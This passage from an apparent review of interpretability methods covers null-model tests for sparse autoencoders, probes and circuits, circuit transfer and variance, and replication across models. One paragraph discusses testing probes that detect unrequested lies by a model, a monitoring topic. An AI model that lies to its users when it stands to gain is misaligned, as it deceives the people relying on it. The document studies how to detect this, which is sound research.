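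The individual features help to explain the overlap. In the random versions, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to label, which raises the average score. One responded to "papers" and was labelled correctly. Others were labelled less accurately. A feature in a fully random network responded to "Stark", and its top passages mentioned the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, but its label was about people or bodies with authority over something.

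Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens while still matching their labels. The spread did not grow in the random models. SAEs on trained models therefore find something that SAEs on random models do not, but the average label score does not reflect it.

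The overlap between trained and random networks may not hold everywhere. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated trained from random single-layer networks, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because each word is rare and already meaningful, so a network can produce sensible-looking features just by passing words along.

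### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder stores each feature's direction. One baseline froze the decoder at random directions, and another froze the encoder's weights at random values. A "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions change during training but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction (1 means no change).

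They trained these SAEs, with 73,728 features each, on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They report three main scores besides label quality. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces. Single-feature probing picks the feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature alone predicts the property. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. The results for one common type of SAE, averaged over three training runs, were:

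| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on label quality and the fully trained one 0.90. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline does well on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and several types of baseline, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

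The soft-frozen baseline is also only partly random. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so training can add a component of length 0.6, in whatever direction is useful, to a random component of length 0.8. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which leaves much less room for training, the editing score fell to 0.681, still only 0.04 below the fully trained SAE. On probing, entirely random directions scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. With so many features to choose from, some will line up with a given concept by luck, so a probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence of learned features.

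### Testing a result against null models

Méloux and colleagues propose turning such comparisons into a formal test. They begin with their own small version of the salmon experiment. They randomised all the weights of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and, at every layer, extracted the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

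A probe trained on activations from the same random network also predicted sentiment with some success. This result is harder to dismiss because the probe found real information. Even a random network gives different activations to "wonderful" and "dreadful", so a probe can predict sentiment from the words themselves, without using anything BERT learned in training.

To run the test, a researcher chooses a score T, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and applies the whole method to the trained network to get T_obs. She then applies it to B null models, getting a score T_null from each, and calculates

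p = (1 + number of null models with T_null ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is (1 + 0) / (20 + 1) = 1/21, or about 0.048, which occurs when none of them reaches the trained network's score. If the trained network were just another draw from the same population, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. Twenty null models are therefore enough to get p below 5%, and 100 are enough to get it below 1%. As with the salmon, running multiple tests calls for a stricter threshold. Someone who tests each of BERT's 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p to be at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, which takes at least 239 null models.

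The meaning of a small p depends on the null model:

| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | That any network of this shape would give the result |
| Some layers reinitialised | The rest of the network, such as trained embeddings | That the result comes entirely from the parts left intact |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | That a claim about particular neurons would hold equally well for arbitrary directions |
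| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | That the probe is only fitting chance patterns |

A poorly chosen null model can make the test useless. A linear probe can rotate its weights to match rotated activations, so rotation is the wrong null model for a claim that some property is linearly decodable. Shuffled labels are too easy to beat if the concern is information in the input, because the probe on random BERT would probably beat them. Méloux and colleagues also suggest partly trained versions of the network, which can show whether a result depends on the later stages of training.

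They tried the test on ordinary BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random versions of the network. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but on no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers did better than the random versions. These results show that accuracy above guessing, which many probing studies report as their main evidence, can come almost entirely from the words in the input. They don't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment or grammar, and the gap between its sentiment scores and the lower random ones grew in later layers.

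### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Circuits can also be compared with random circuits from the same trained network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made this comparison for six circuits, including Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit. They defined a circuit by its edges, the connections between components, and built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size.

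A circuit passes the sufficiency test if there is significant evidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect object circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, so a collection of components does not match its faithfulness just by being large.

Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal one:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples.
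- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

Two hand-built circuits passed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. A small transformer's circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests. The indirect object circuit failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on faithfulness. It had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality check, which tested whole heads rather than single edges.

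A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no significant departure from the ideal, so poor circuits can pass if the test has little statistical power. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

They also found that removing the indirect object circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size, as expected, but also more than removing the entire model. The second result appeared when they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence with key words changed, but not when they replaced them with zeros. A large effect from removing a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is a good one.

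### What a random network still does

A random network does process its input, unlike a dead salmon. Suppose the vector x entering a layer is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is mostly zeros. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, it outputs Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that finds a "papers" feature in a random network may therefore be describing the activations correctly.

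Real layers also include nonlinear steps, for which this argument does not strictly hold. Heap and colleagues tested small random networks on artificial data and found signs that these networks preserve this kind of structure and may even add to it. They do not settle which effect matters more in random transformers. On either account, a positive result on a random network may be correct, but it is a mistake to credit the same result in a trained network to training.

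For claims about learning, the important quantity is the size of the difference between the trained network and the null model. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier finding that language models represent geography. They trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, and did the same for 100 versions of the model that had the trained embeddings but random layers. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The embeddings alone gave about 0.45, which fell gradually to about 0.38 through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the gap was far too large to be chance. Most of the trained model's score therefore came from information already in the embeddings of the place names, and the layers made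 a real but much smaller contribution. A comparison with guessing alone could have credited the layers with the whole score.

A small difference between trained and random networks is harder to interpret, because either training added little or the measure misses what it added. Label scores barely separated the larger trained Pythia models from random ones, but the spread of features over tokens did separate them.

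Even a large difference between a trained network and random ones is limited evidence that an explanation is correct, and Méloux and colleagues call correcting for dead salmon "a low bar". A probe can do better on the trained network than on 100 random ones by reading information that later layers never use. Two incompatible circuits could also both outperform the same null models, because the evidence often fits more than one explanation.

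## Testing explanations on new inputs

Researchers usually run controls such as random networks on the same kind of input as the original study, so those controls cannot show how widely an explanation applies. To find that out, researchers need to keep the same network and change the inputs.

### The indirect object circuit on longer passages

Nainani and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit on prompts where the three-step algorithm should fail. One set resembles Wang and colleagues' passages about Mary's good day. It mentions both names twice, which leaves the algorithm with no name to output. Another set mentions Mary a third time. On 200 prompts of each kind, the average logit differences were:

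| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit rediscovered on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model's preference for the right name weakened with each extra mention, but the original circuit's score stayed high. With three mentions, the circuit was unfaithful because its score was 2.6 times the model's.

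The ablation caused this. The heads that detect repeated names need information from the position where the repetition occurs, and the original circuit includes the connections that carry it only from the second "John". Testing the circuit means ablating everything else, including the connections from the second "Mary". The heads therefore detect only that "John" occurs twice, and later heads push the answer away from that name. In the full model, where both sets of connections are intact, one of the S-Inhibition Heads attends about equally to the two repeated names.

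Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new prompts. The search found all 26 heads and 110 connections of the original circuit, plus ten connections for each extra mention of Mary. These circuits recovered between 75% and 80% of the model's logit difference.

The heads therefore generalised, but the English description of the algorithm did not. Under that description, the model has no basis for choosing between two repeated names, yet it still tends to choose Mary. The researchers traced part of this preference to an early head that attends mostly to whichever name came first. Both the model and the new circuit did better when Mary came first.

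### Circuits for different variants of a task

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit largely by hand, but newer methods search for circuits automatically. To save computation, these methods estimate each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. They score each connection by averaging its estimates over a set of prompts, then keep the connections with the highest scores.

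Rai and colleagues used such a method, called EAP-IG, on 32 variants of four tasks. Seven variants were of the indirect object task, 17 of the task about which item is in which box, five of addition, and three of continuing a repeated list of names. The researchers compared variants that differ in one respect, such as whether a sentence is active or passive, or whether it uses names or labels like "Person X". For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on 200 other prompts from the same variant and on the other variants' prompts. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the tasks it could do.

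To judge whether the circuit from variant i transfers to variant j, they compared it with j's own circuit on j's test prompts:

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the two circuits, and D_j is the set of test prompts. If j's own circuit, C_j, scores 0.90 and the borrowed circuit, C_i, scores 0.75, the shortfall Δ is 0.15, or 15 points.

Some shortfalls could come from the choice of test prompts, so Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor. They drew two random samples with replacement from a variant's 200 test prompts and scored the variant's own circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores as the floor. A transfer counted as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 points. They excluded one pair whose floor was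 about 122 points, because the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model, making the denominator of f nearly zero.

That left 136 pairs:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures came from prompts that put eight items in eight boxes. Qwen's circuit for the eighth item scored 0.93 on questions about that item, while its circuit for the first item scored 0.27 on the same questions. (For the first-item circuit on its own prompts, the paper's main text gives a score of 0.93, but the full results give 0.80.) Circuits transferred less well between items whose positions were further apart. In the indirect object task, circuits found on prompts with names failed on prompts with labels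 like "Person X", and vice versa, in all three models.

Other circuits carried over well. Circuits transferred in both directions between every pair of repeated-list variants. When the researchers swapped circuits among three versions of an addition problem written in words, all the scores stayed at 0.96 or above.

Items in boxes account for 101 of the 136 pairs, and each variant appears in several pairs, so 43 out of 136 does not estimate how often circuits transfer in general. The failures vary greatly in size. In both one-way failures on addition, the borrowed circuit fell short by about three points or less and still scored at least 0.90.

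The rule also ignores scores that are too high. Qwen's circuit for eight items scored 1.98 on prompts with two items, about as far above the full model's score as the empty circuit's score is below it. Under the rule, this is still a successful transfer because the two-item circuit scored only 1.11. If an explanation should match the model, 1.98 is a failure for the same reason the original indirect object circuit failed on the longer passages.

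The noise floor covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58, which gives an indication of how much the circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. Between variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Most pairs of variants therefore had circuits nearly as similar as two searches on a single variant would produce, and some of the smaller shortfalls may reflect an unlucky search.

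### One circuit for two mechanisms

Averaging over prompts can also hide a difference between mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single Llama circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half items in boxes. They also found a circuit for each task separately:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on items in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Items in boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
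| Both, half each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the separate circuit for that task. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's faithfulness would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

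This does not happen with every mixture or method. With an older, cruder method of estimating effects, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on the items-in-boxes task.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they record the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total estimated effect. They compress each record to 20 numbers, use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records, and search for a circuit for each group.

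When a dataset combined two tasks, every group contained prompts from only one of them. The method also separated the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction well. It placed all of the indirect object prompts, and 87% to 99% of the prompts about boxes, in groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% that random grouping would give.

The circuits for these groups were less clearly separated than the prompts. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced such a separation in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups to the number of variants, because the automatic choice produced too many groups. Someone with an ordinary dataset would not know the number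 of variants, so the groups are best treated as hypotheses to test, which is how Rai and colleagues treat them.

### Variation between samples, wordings and prompts

Before attributing a difference between two circuits to the inputs, a researcher needs to know how much circuits differ when nothing important has changed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year.

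Patching connections one at a time in GPT-2 Small, without approximation, showed that a connection's effect varied considerably from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean effect. When a gradient approximation was used instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated whole circuit searches on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset. Each sample was the same size as the original dataset, but with some prompts repeated and others missing. Circuits from different bootstrap samples had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping exceeds 0.8.

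New data changed the circuits less than resampling old data did, which is odd because new data also bring sampling noise. This may be partly because bootstrap samples contain fewer distinct prompts. The circuits also often matched the model poorly. On average, those from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts, so faithful circuits may not be as unstable.

The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. In one task, changing how the method averaged scores and replaced activations produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.09. But the circuits in that comparison had only 10 to 33 connections, so a few borderline connections could noticeably change the overlap.

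Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the causes of three kinds of variation. They attribute part of the variation under resampling to how EAP-IG estimates effects. The method moves the input in K small steps from an altered prompt to the original one. Let a_k be an activation after k steps and g_k the gradient of the output with respect to that activation at that point. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient:

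(a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

Their replacement, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

For example, suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first step, when the gradient is 0.1, and by 1 in the second, when the gradient is 1.0. EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.55 = 5.5. CEAP gives 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, which is closer to the activation's actual contribution because the gradient was small while most of the change happened. Wu and colleagues proved that, when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much patching them would matter, and that EAP-IG does not always do so. In tests on four models, they searched for circuits on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset. The circuits CEAP found on different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

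A better estimate did not remove the variation caused by rephrasing. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups, a pattern that noise alone would not produce. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia 160M.

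They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also doubt that adjusting a task's circuit can control a model reliably. In one example, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made singular verbs more likely on another.

This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues' study, which found high circuit overlap under paraphrasing (0.80 in the version published at ICML 2026). Wu and colleagues cite that study for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, and they searched for circuits over whole datasets, not single prompts. The results could also be compatible if most paraphrases stay within one group of templates. A test of generalisation therefore needs wordings that differ enough to reach another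 group, and these are hard to choose before the groups are known.

Wu and colleagues call the variation in faithfulness from prompt to prompt "largely benign". They measure unfaithfulness as |1 − Q_C / Q_N|, where Q_N is the shift in the full model's output between the altered and original prompts, and Q_C is the shift in the circuit's output. If the model shifts by 0.50 and the circuit by 0.40, unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the model shifts by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.03, unfaithfulness is 2, although the gap between the two shifts is only a fifth as large.

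Extreme unfaithfulness scores mostly came from dividing by a tiny shift in the model, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, and larger circuits reached about 80. Some of the variation may still matter, because on prompts where the model shifts little, the connections left out of the circuit make up a larger share of the total estimated effect. The circuit is therefore a less complete account of those prompts.

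### Shared circuits and the model's own generalisation

The studies above mostly test whether a circuit still works on inputs the model can handle. Circuits may also help predict which inputs it can handle. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models from six families on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

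For each model and format, the researchers identified the 1% of units that contributed most to the model's preference between its own answer to a problem and its own answer to the same problem with the signs reversed. Using the model's own answers let them study formats in which it was usually wrong. The average overlap between these units and the circuit for digits was 0.145 in English, 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian. Accuracy was also highest in English and lowest in Italian. Within each language, models with greater overlap tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not statistically significant. Thirteen models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely.

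The researchers also measured how strongly each problem written in words engaged the circuit for digits. Accuracy was close to zero when engagement was low, and it rose with stronger engagement, though the model still often failed. The measure therefore predicts failure better than success. De Varda and colleagues used direct patching to check that the circuit's involvement mattered, but did not establish what computation it performs.

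On Llama 3.1 8B, a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness as well as engagement did or better. In English, uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness and engagement for 11.0%. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Engagement still added some information, but uncertainty is the more useful measure if the only goal is to predict mistakes, especially in Spanish.

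In Rai and colleagues' experiment, Llama's circuit for problems such as "10 + 50 =" transferred well to word problems. These prompts asked the question in words but kept the numbers as digits, and the model answered nearly all of them correctly. Changes described as putting a problem "in words" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) looked for similar links within addition. Sun gave Google's Gemma 2 2B addition problems covering all 64 combinations of number lengths from one to eight digits. For each combination, Sun scored every connection in the model by how much ablating it changed performance, then compared the rankings between combinations. With a cut-off correlation of 0.6, the combinations fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with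 a longer second number. Although the order of the numbers does not affect a sum, the model's accuracy also differed between these two types of problem, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

The number of families depends on the cut-off, and at 0.4 there was only one. Sun suggests that unstable circuits may cause the failures, but the comparison is correlational. Unfamiliar problems could both reduce accuracy and make the estimated effects noisier.

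### Neurons, simplified models, probes and steering

Researchers knew before most circuit studies that an apparent explanation could depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. The top sentences from each dataset seemed to share a clear theme, but the themes were unrelated.

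The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top sentences and which were drawn at random. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets drawn at random. They also agreed on 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was special. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

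Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and to have something in common. In another dataset, the furthest sentences lie in a different region and share something else. More examples from the first dataset would only appear to confirm the mistaken label, so the researchers recommend testing on several datasets.

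A simplified model can also match a network on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the main directions found in 1,000 training sequences. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

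Another simplification made the layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, this version did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate. Someone studying the simplified models would therefore underestimate the network in one case and overestimate it in the other. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

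Probes can have the same problem when the data changes. In the arithmetic study, de Varda and colleagues trained two probes on problems written in digits to predict whether Llama's answer would be correct, then applied them to problems written in words. In all three languages, engagement of the circuit for digits accounted for at least as much of the variation as either probe. Engagement accounted for only 5.3% in Spanish, so neither probe accounted for more than that.

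A probe for deception may face a larger change in inputs. Researchers can train it on lies they have told a model to produce, but its purpose is to detect lies that nobody requested. A good test would hold out whole situations, such as every conversation in which the model has something to gain from lying, because a random tenth of the training conversations would not show whether the probe can detect unrequested lies. The test would also include honest statements from those situations, since the probe might otherwise be detecting the situation rather than the lie.

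Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to push its output towards some property, such as truthfulness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes several reasons why they often work poorly on new data. The direction that represents a property may differ between topics or styles. The right strength may vary from prompt to prompt, so a fixed strength would have too little effect on some and unintended effects on others. A strong push may also produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. These hypotheses call for different remedies, since adjusting the strength for each prompt would not help if the direction itself were wrong.

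*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) took vectors found on one set of prompts and applied them to new topics and genres. It compared the output from each vector with the output from the same vector plus a perpendicular one. The differences were mostly small, so the two versions remained roughly interchangeable. But the test did not measure whether either version still had the intended effect on the new prompts.

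### The November 2026 question about readable neurons

The BERT result is relevant to a recent claim about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described with as few active MLP neurons as SAE features. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that units in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many modules for each input, tend to respond to one concept at a time. The interpretability company Goodfire went further in two posts, describing neurons as "already clean".

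In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results were based on. According to the post's summary, Goodfire had three main findings. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons were active in only one context and for one reason. Automatically written explanations could be used to predict when neurons would be active.

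All three findings could depend on the dataset. An average loss, for instance, can hide serious damage to a rare kind of text. If jailbreaks made up 0.1% of the test data, and removing activations doubled the loss on them, the average would rise by only about 0.1%. Explanations could also predict activity well on new text from the same source but fail on text from other sources, as a label based on Quora questions would have done for BERT's neuron 221.

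testingthewaters suggests testing the explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes a baseline: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. These are reasonable tests, but the post reports no experiments. It gives reasons to check how far Goodfire's results extend, and no evidence that they fail on other data.

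### What a failed transfer shows

When an explanation fails on new inputs, it may have been wrong or incomplete from the start. Searching again on the new inputs can help show whether it was. For the longer passages about Mary and John, the search returned the same heads with extra connections, which researchers could not have found using the original prompts. In the bracket experiment, the simplification was at fault, because the network handled the new patterns and the simplified version did not.

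A model may also have several mechanisms, in which case a circuit could be right about its own prompts and fail on others. The best evidence for this is a pair of circuits that each fail on the other's prompts by more than the noise floor, which is the shortfall that repeated searches on the same prompts would produce. Rai and colleagues found seven such pairs by their own criterion, though in three of them one of the shortfalls exceeded the noise floor by two points or less. The circuits for names and letter labels in GPT-2 Small are a clearer case, with shortfalls of 27.0 and 12.7 points against a floor of 4.0. Even there, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.30, compared with 0.026 for random circuits of the same size, so the mechanisms probably share some parts.

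The researchers may also have defined the task too loosely, so that it includes prompts the model processes differently. Rai and colleagues would use the model's computation to decide which prompts a circuit should cover. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, but they also see separate circuits as a weakness in the model. They argue that a person can apply one rule to all the templates, so a model that needs several rules has compressed what it learned less well than it could have.

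If researchers define a task as the set of prompts a circuit explains, the circuit cannot fail on that task, and the claim that it generalises is empty. They could avoid this by first stating a rule for which prompts belong to the task, such as "all passages in which both names occur twice", and then testing the circuit on prompts they did not use to form the rule. Rai and colleagues' clustering does not yet provide such a rule, because they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

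## Testing explanations on other models and repeated training runs

An explanation that holds for every phrasing of a task in GPT-2 Small may still be true only of that model. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, so changing any of these gives a different instance. Researchers can study only a skewed sample of the possible instances, because companies and laboratories build models for their own commercial or research purposes.

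Someone auditing a chatbot before release might reply that she only needs to understand that chatbot. Automatic circuit searches strengthen this reply, since researchers could use them to analyse each new model from scratch. Trott answers that researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble each other, and that much of the field does aim at general claims. Whether circuits recur across models also affects how researchers should spend their time. If every model has different circuits, months spent on the details of one circuit will teach them little about the next model.

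### What it means for two models to have the same circuit

Trott lists five ways in which a circuit or component in one model can correspond to one in another:

- Function: components in both models do the same job, such as copying a name into the output, wherever they sit. Trott treats this as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.
- Position: the components sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the model.
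- Development: they appear at a similar point in training, such as after two billion tokens.
- Relation: they connect to other components in the same way. For example, the heads that copy names might read from heads that suppress the repeated name.
- Configuration: their weights form a similar geometric pattern. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a fairly simple pattern in the weights of one kind of head, which researchers could look for in other models.

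Two circuits can perform the same function in different positions, so a claim that a circuit recurs is incomplete unless researchers specify whether its function, its position or both match.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested development and position on a simple component, a head that attends from each token to the one before it. In "Mary gave an apple", it attends from "gave" to "Mary". He used nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The versions of each model differ only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The extra runs come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

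Trott ran each model on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. He scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token:

R_h = [A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + … + A_h(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

Here A_h(i,j) is the attention weight from token i to token j in head h, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that attended only to the preceding token would score 1.

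In all four model sizes, the highest score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. A single curve fitted to all 36 models had an R² of 0.95, but the agreement is somewhat less precise than this suggests. Every model starts low and ends high, so one curve will fit well if the rises happen at roughly the same time. Most of the checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 steps, so few show the later part of the rise.

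Position varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they tended only weakly towards the middle layers, and the results for position, unlike those for timing, changed when Trott measured attention in another way. He measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so he could not tell whether the models use the heads, or whether they use them in the same way.

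The position of a less basic mechanism also varied. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) searched nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model for heads that help it choose between the senses of an ambiguous word. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that the layers containing the most important heads differed from seed to seed.

### The indirect object circuit across training and scale

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied whole circuits for four tasks, including indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement. They tracked these circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

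Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance stayed roughly the same.

Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the indirect object circuit to find out whether the algorithm had also changed. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads expected to carry it out by the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed to it. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly stable through training and were also high in the larger models.

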